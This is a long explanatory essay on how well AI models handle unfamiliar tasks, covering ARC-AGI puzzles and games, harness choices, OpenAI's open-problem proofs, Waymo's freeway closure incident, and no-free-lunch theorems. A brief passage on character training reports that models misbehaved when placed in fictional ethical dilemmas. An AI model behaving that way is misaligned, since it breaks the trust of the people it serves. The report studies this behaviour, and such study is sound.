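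The test result gives the model information that was in neither its weights nor its own reasoning. A model can wrongly conclude that a rule is right, but a program that outputs 8 instead of 10 has definitely failed. Passing every test is weaker evidence, because several rules can fit the same examples. Adding (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to x² + 1 leaves the three answers above unchanged but changes the answer for 5 from 26 to 32, and only the model's inductive bias favours 26.

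Chollet and colleagues describe several loops of this kind for ARC. One by Jeremy Berman writes its candidate rules in plain English, and one by Eric Pang writes them as Python programs and builds a library of useful pieces of code. Both generate many candidates, test them on the puzzle's examples and improve the most promising ones. Another system, SOAR, also trains its language model on its own attempts, so what it finds while solving some puzzles can help with later ones.

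Loops can help a lot, but they are expensive. In late 2025, software from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the second version of ARC from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

A loop can only test ideas the model comes up with. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the contest, therefore argues that the model still needs enough knowledge of the subject, and that the task must allow answers to be checked. It calls this dependence on knowledge strange because it believes human reasoning has no such limit. This overstates the contrast, since people also do much worse when their existing knowledge doesn't fit a task, such as finding the longest route through a set of points.

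A more practical limit is that the model needs a way to check its ideas. If someone invents a variant of chess, a programmer can write software that rejects illegal moves and recognises a win, and a model can use it to test its ideas over many practice games. But for a question such as how voters will react to a new tax, nobody can test the model's ideas before the answer is needed.

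## Can current models solve puzzles and games they have never seen?

The leading models can now solve nearly all of the unfamiliar puzzles and games in the best-known tests, provided they can keep their reasoning from one move to the next. On the newest test, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and one scored 100% in November. Researchers disagree about how fair the set-ups were and how much of the improvement came from practice on similar tasks.

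### Three collections of new tasks

ARC Prize runs three tests, all based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. The first, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), is a collection of grid puzzles. In a typical puzzle, each example grid has green outlines on a black background, and its answer is the same grid with every fully enclosed area colored yellow. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

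ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. For example, a legend at the edge of the grid might show that shapes with one hole are red and shapes with two holes are blue, so the solver must count the holes in each grey shape and recolour it. People take about five minutes. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that a solver gets two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. ARC Prize published 1,120 of these puzzles and keeps another 240 hidden.

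ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, mouse clicks. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another applies paint with it. The player has to discover what the keys do and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

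The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. As a rough check, they considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 hidden ones are harder and mostly work in different ways, so a score on the public games means much less than the same score on the hidden ones.

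### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. The score for each completed level is

(human baseline / player's actions)²

At launch, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best human tester needed, and the maximum score was 100%. If that tester needed 10 actions and a model needed 100, the model scored (10/100)², or 1%. A model that needed twice as many actions as the tester scored 25%.

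Later levels count more, because a player can sometimes get through the first by luck. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. The final score is the average over all games.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two changes that ARC Prize soon made to the scoring. The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions taken by the testers who finished it. It had been the second-best tester's count, which depended partly on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest count out of reach. If the median were 14 actions, the formula would give the model that took 100 actions about 2%. The maximum score for a level also rose to 115%, so that one weak level no longer rules out a perfect score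 for the game. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, because it squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15.) Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

In official tests, a model also has to stop once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The model in the example would have to stop after 70 actions and score zero for the level.

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public and describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The designers revised or dropped games that failed this check. But on the public games, which are the easier ones, only 145 of 342 individual attempts (about 42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3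 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore far above what an ordinary person achieves.

### Progress on the grid puzzles

For years, ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of its hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and GPT-4o solved only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called this an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models". The best models now score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

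Entrants took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's annual contest runs every entry offline on four modest graphics processors (GPUs) for at most 12 hours, so entrants can't use the large commercial models. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. The team used a language model with 4 billion weights, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize.

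Commercial models had already reached this level. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. Both models attempted a different set of hidden puzzles from the contest entries and had far more computing power.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed at the games

Success on the puzzles did not at first carry over to the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the games.

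The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and two steps later it had seen another key apply paint, but it never used the two keys together to copy the pattern in the corner.

The models also mistook new games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as a version of Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. Chess masters made a similar mistake when they saw a familiar checkmate and overlooked a faster one.

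Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the first win hadn't exposed the error, and the model kept clicking on the targets.

ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 listed many theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. But the test software discarded GPT-5.5's private reasoning after every action. A model that loses its reasoning will naturally keep reconsidering what game it is playing, so part of GPT-5.5's failure may have come from the test. The researchers also had to run GPT-5.5 in a separate mode to get its explanations, so these don't come from the runs that produced its score.

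### GPT-6 Astra's results

The software around a model, called a harness, controls the model's input, memory and tools. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer offers. For GPT-6 Astra, this harness preserves the private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

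The table shows the best scores on hidden games. ARC Prize introduced the second harness in September, so the earlier models have only one score.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
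| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller or cheaper models still score close to zero on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but scored 2.55% on the games. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on the puzzles and 2.82% on the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

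The comparison favours the model in one respect, because only moves in the game count as actions and a model can reason at length before each one. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for finishing it, but nothing extra for using fewer moves, so some may have preferred trying things out to thinking ahead.

During the game, Astra made up a compact code and used it to write down the objects, their positions and the rules. In one game with mechanisms that extend and retract, its plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. Another note recorded which cell to click to operate each mechanism. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July.

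These notes are much closer to a world model than GPT-5.5's lists of theories. They list the parts of the game and what each action does, and Astra could use them to plan several moves ahead. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened.

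### Which harness is fair?

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra came out, because the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

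According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software made for this test is not. He accepted that using different settings for different companies could make their scores harder to compare, and asked companies to report settings and costs clearly.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, while the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning. The Standard harness therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning a game. This changes the ranking, as Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but loses to it with the Provider Adapter.

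Astra's scores at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

The choice of harness also affects how much progress is measured. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

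When software is written specifically for these games, its designers may supply part of the solution. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. This suggests that such harnesses don't carry over to games their designers had not seen, but the evidence is less clear than *ARC-AGI-3* claims, because bp35 is also much harder for people. Half of the testers finished tr87, while one in seven finished bp35.

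ARC Prize is right, though, to keep scores on public games off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying people's moves.

### What worked offline

The ARC-AGI-3 contest allows entrants one GPU and nine hours, without internet access. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% on hidden games, though the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. No commercial model had scored that high in ARC Prize's official tests before September.

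Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, the agent uses an open model with 27 billion weights and treats each game as a programming problem. It turns the state of the game into Python variables, writes and runs code to study it, takes an action and looks at the result. To avoid running out of space, it keeps only its instructions and the recent history. The team found that handmade tools made the agent perform worse, and that most of the gains came from better models and from giving the model pictures of the board.

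The entries in second and third place in June were simpler. Both showed a model images of the game, asked for its next few moves and kept a running summary of what it had learned. The second-place entry added a rule that stops the agent from clicking on types of object that never respond. The third-place entry had extra components for comparing several possible moves, but they were all switched off in its best run.

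*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that did well in both contests, scoring 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games. These scores come from the contest's public leaderboard, not the private ranking that decided the prizes. For the puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs that might express the hidden rule, and another agent checks and revises their answers. For the games, each agent tests a theory with a short series of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful code in files. When its context fills up, it can start again from those files.

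The model's weights don't change in response to a test game, so this is a fairly clear case of a fixed network adapting to a new task through written records. The files also serve much the same purpose offline as preserved reasoning does for Astra.

Frieder credits the result to many design choices working together, including heavy compression to fit a model with 176 billion weights onto the contest's hardware. Better open models must also have helped a great deal. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own tests, compared with 24% for the purpose-built system that won the 2025 contest.

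### Does practice on similar puzzles explain the gains?

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles raised scores on the first two tests. A company can have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so few of the hidden test puzzles would be very different from all of them.

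ARC Prize's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been public since 2019. The evidence doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

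Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives a better idea of how well a network can do by training on similar puzzles. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore needs less adaptation than it seems to, while ARC-AGI-2 is harder to solve this way.

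Human knowledge can also replace training data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles without a neural network. Their program uses handwritten detectors for common patterns to guide its search for short rules that reproduce the examples.

It is harder to tell whether models were trained on tasks similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. A company could learn little about the hidden games from the 25 public ones, but it could have trained its models on thousands of invented games in the same style. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out.

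It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because models that did very badly in the official tests could already play well when run with other software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Claude Opus 4.8 reached 99% on the public games, with the stronger Fable 5 replaying those on which Opus scored below 80. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test on hidden games. An agent described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) has to predict the result of each series of moves before making it. It scored 50.2% on the public games with GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% in the official test.

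The public games are easier, and the designers of this software could study them, so these scores are higher than the models would get on new games. But neither team changed the models' weights, so the models must already have had much of the ability to work out a small game's rules. They needed a way to record what they had learned and test it.

An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how much a model's performance depended on practice, which matters a lot for any claim that models learn as efficiently as people. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts prior knowledge against a learner, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken in the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen a game, if both made the same moves.

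### What the runs cost

Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that hidden set. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so the model cost roughly 27 times as much. ARC Prize also calculates that powering a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent in electricity. That comparison favors the brain, because the price of using a commercial model also covers hardware and staff.

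Costs depend heavily on the harness, and better results often cost less. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, probably because it made many more moves on levels it had not worked out. The NVIDIA agent scored 85.1% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $20 per game, not much more than a human tester's pay.

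### What ARC Prize does not claim

OpenAI presented Astra's score as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize accepts that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar game and reach a goal without instructions, which is what the test was designed to measure. But it notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and no randomness. They are also short, because the designers wanted people to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes, and a wrong guess wastes a few moves at most. A new job or a scientific problem can take months, with late or misleading feedback and no agreed goal. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, with tasks that require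 new ideas instead of discovering rules a designer has already written.

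## What do solved research problems and everyday failures show?

The people who designed ARC Prize's games knew how to win them, but nobody knows the answer to an open research problem when a model starts work on it. A model that solves one therefore can't be recalling a published solution. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. That year, driverless cars also drove into a freeway closure, and leading language models answered some "what if" questions well and others badly. Any explanation of how models handle new situations has to account for both the successes and the failures.

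### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim by the computer scientist Subhash Khot about how hard certain puzzles are. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof.

We can picture the puzzle as a large set of clocks, each with p hours on its face, and a list of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p)

Each equation sets how many hours apart two clocks should be. On five-hour clocks, x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 2 can all be true. If the last equation were x₁ − x₃ = 3, at most two could be true.

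The puzzle is easy if every equation can be true at once. You can set one clock to any hour, and each equation that involves it then fixes the hour of another clock. The puzzle becomes hard when a few equations are wrong and nobody knows which, because one wrong equation makes every later clock in the chain wrong.

According to the conjecture, for large enough p, it is NP-hard to make even 1% of the equations true, even if some setting of the clocks makes 99% of them true. p must be large because setting the clocks at random makes a share 1/p of the equations true on average, which is more than 1% if p is below 100. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a vast range of other hard problems, which most computer scientists doubt exist. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard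 to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, first reacted on the day of the release, in messages published by her husband, Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information in a longer form so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few places. Researchers had already tried two well-known codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck with both.

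Moshkovitz also found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, so this was a first impression. She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts. In the abstract of a later talk, included in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she still treats the code as the innovation but describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The construction is therefore new but recognisably builds on the Hadamard code. The proof also has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, so its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

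This is very strong evidence against pure memorisation, because a specialist who had spent 17 years on the problem would probably have recognised a construction copied from the literature.

Claims that a model has solved an open problem still need checking, because the answer may already be published. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the answers online, according to *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025). A challenge called First Proof avoided this by using ten questions whose answers mathematicians had never published. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's attempts were probably correct (OpenAI, 2026). But The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way, so the result doesn't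 show what the model could have done alone.

### Progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems

The Unique Games proof was among 722 papers that OpenAI released that day. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Within days, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign.

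*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

A success rate of 6% is extraordinary for problems that had defeated experts, but the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* points out that we can't judge from impressive results alone how common such successes are among problems that matter. The October figure of 4,000 is much more informative than what OpenAI disclosed when it announced ten solutions in August. Its researcher Noam Brown said then only that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics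 Problems*.

Current AI may be able to solve problems that are missing from the list. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI had not solved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a central question about the limits of quantum computers. About a month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model and its own software.

### New results from old methods

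A proof can be new even if most of its parts are familiar. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The paper introduces a new technical tool, a sieve, but according to Leech and colleagues, its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

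This result is significant even if it only recombines known ideas. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Fodor and Pylyshyn also said that neural networks couldn't systematically combine familiar parts in new ways, so recombination is itself evidence against their claim. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. It used ideas from a distant field, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

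Lucky guesses can't explain most of the October results either. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by chance. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

The results are weaker evidence of how the model would do outside mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the system's design nor its training. From what was known, Marcus wrote, the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no use beyond fields where software can check answers. Marcus also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but the figure of 4,000 largely resolves that complaint. The objection about training still matters, because mathematics fills a huge number of papers and textbooks, and a company can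 generate endless practice problems and have software mark them.

### Waymo's cars at a closed freeway

In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

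Waymo found that the same cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. A closure also works like a rule change, because the car must stay out of a lane it should normally follow. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and reacted badly.

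People judge a car and a mathematical model by very different standards. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and software can recognise a correct answer. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose a car handles 99.99% of unusual situations correctly. The chance that it gets through 10,000 of them without a mistake is

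0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Some of the contrast between mathematics and driving therefore comes from which outcomes get attention, since a model that usually fails can become famous for one proof and a car that almost never fails can make the news for one mistake. That doesn't explain all of the contrast, because most of OpenAI's results needed only one run. But within a single three-hour run, a model can try and abandon many approaches, which a car approaching a barrier at speed can't do.

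### Training a model's character

Companies also want a language model's good behaviour to carry over to situations they didn't foresee. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

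Some training carries over much better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test that put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

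Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. This looks like another case of several rules fitting the same data, since a model could pass the test by learning to behave well in general or only in stories of a certain kind. Advising a person looks nothing like those stories, so behaviour learned only for such stories would not help the model do it. This explanation is a guess, but it would explain why the less direct training worked better.

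These two sources are compatible because Lindsey describes what often happens and Kutasov and colleagues describe what worked in particular experiments. Those experiments used older models, so we don't know how well the same methods work on the latest ones.

### "What if" questions

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They collected the questions from websites about imaginary science, fictional worlds and alternative history. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the models' explanations.

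The researchers used GPT-5.4 as the judge. It split each answer into claims and identified which claims the answer presented as causes of others. The "links" score is the share of these causal connections that the answer clearly supports. The "checklist" score measures how well the answer covers points the researchers had listed for that question, such as staying true to the premise and admitting uncertainty. The overall score averages the two across all questions, including 28 that mix science and society.

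| Model | Science: links | Science: checklist | History and society: links | History and society: checklist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
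| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 52.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

Every model did better on science than on history and society, and most of the difference came from the causal links. In answers that scored below 60, every model's most common problem was a gap in the causal chain. Five of the six models also drifted from the premise in 30% to 39% of these weak answers, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.5.

These scores are a rough guide at best. The links score measures whether an answer spells out its reasoning, so a wrong answer could still score well. Three human raters mostly agreed with GPT-5.4's scores, but without scores for answers written by people, we can't tell whether 65% is poor. The models are no longer the best available. GPT-5.5 also failed almost completely on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but GPT-6 Astra mastered them a few months later.

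### Does feedback explain the pattern?

One possible explanation is that models handle a new case well when they can get feedback on it before their answer counts. A model searching for a proof can check each step and go back when one fails. But a self-driving car at a road closure can't try out a response first, and a model asked how history would have gone without smartphones can't test its answer.

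The best evidence for this is Koplow and colleagues' experiment with random formulas, which changed the feedback and kept the task the same. On the longest formulas, the models almost always failed without tools and usually succeeded when they could run code. But the code also did exact calculations for them, so feedback probably explains only part of the gain.

OpenAI's papers are a second test of whether feedback matters, because a proof's correctness is much easier to check than its readability. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and missing explanations in the Unique Games paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Chaim Goodman-Strauss, who found novel ideas in a paper on tilings but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read". The same model could correctly prove a famous conjecture and explain the proof badly. We would expect this if feedback mattered, but OpenAI may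 also have put little effort into making the papers readable.

Other cases fit less well. KataGo had exact feedback in training and could search ahead before each move, yet it lost to the ring attacks because the search usually found the danger too late. Feedback has to come while the mistake can still be corrected. A model also has to produce the right idea before it can test it, which would help explain why most of the 4,000 mathematical problems remained unsolved even though their solutions could in principle be checked. In character training, practice on cases close to the test gave the model direct feedback but still transferred poorly. The variety of the training seems to have mattered more in that case.

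The main rival explanation is the amount of related training data. Mathematics has both exact checking and a vast literature, so we can't tell from its successes which matters more. Tasks that have only one of the two are more informative. Koplow and colleagues invented their puzzle, so there was little or no text about it to learn from, but models that could run code solved it almost every time. Much has been written about history, but the models were worse at "what if" questions about history than about science.

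Both comparisons are weak evidence that feedback matters more than the amount of data. They use different models and incompatible scores, and history may be harder to reason about because so many people and institutions react to one another. A better experiment would train several models on different amounts of related material, then give each the same unfamiliar problems with and without a way to check its answers.

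## Do any theorems make the limit fundamental?

A theorem can show that no model could ever do something, whereas experiments only test particular models on particular tasks. Several theorems show that training examples alone can't guarantee success in a new situation. This limit applies to every learner, including people, but a learner can overcome it with extra information or a correct assumption about how the new situation relates to the training examples. Other theorems apply only to transformers, and most of the limit they describe disappears when the model writes out its reasoning.

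### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

Suppose two rules give the same answer to every training case but opposite answers to a new yes-or-no question. A learner (a procedure that turns training data into answers) gets the same data whichever rule is true, so it gives the same answer to the new question, and that answer is wrong under one of the rules. If the learner guesses at random, its chances of being wrong under the two rules still add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

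This proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a bigger network doesn't remove the limit. A million more examples don't help either if both rules fit those too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result for whole regions of inputs. If the training data contain nothing from a region and we assume nothing about the answers there, two problems can match on all the training data but differ in that region.

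A learner can get around this limit if it receives new information. If someone tells a language model that every "cat" now counts as a "dog", its input has changed, so the proof no longer applies. A learner can also succeed by preferring the correct rule. Every learner prefers some rules over others (its inductive bias), but these training data can't show whether those preferences are correct.

### No free lunch

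The "no free lunch" theorems extend this argument from two rules to all possible rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), based only on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. The table shows how many mistakes two of these methods make, both of which guess "tasty" on the first morning.

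| History | Predict the same as yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Of the eight histories, each method makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The same is true of the other 126 methods, because any prediction a method makes on a given morning is wrong in half of the histories that are still possible. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method gets half of its predictions wrong on average.

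David Wolpert proved a general version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Loosely speaking, if we count only errors on cases outside the training set, any learning algorithm does better than any other on as many problems as it does worse. This holds even when one algorithm uses cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-back examples, and the other chooses whichever does worst. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which the average error with k possible answers is (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten.

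These averages give every possible problem the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since even after a thousand tasty bowls, the next one is equally likely to be tasty or not. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers different weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert hasn't justified equal weights either, and they doubt it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations.

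They defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't require assigning weights to the possible problems. Any method that uses only data does badly on some problem that another method does well on, so no single inductive bias suits every possible problem.

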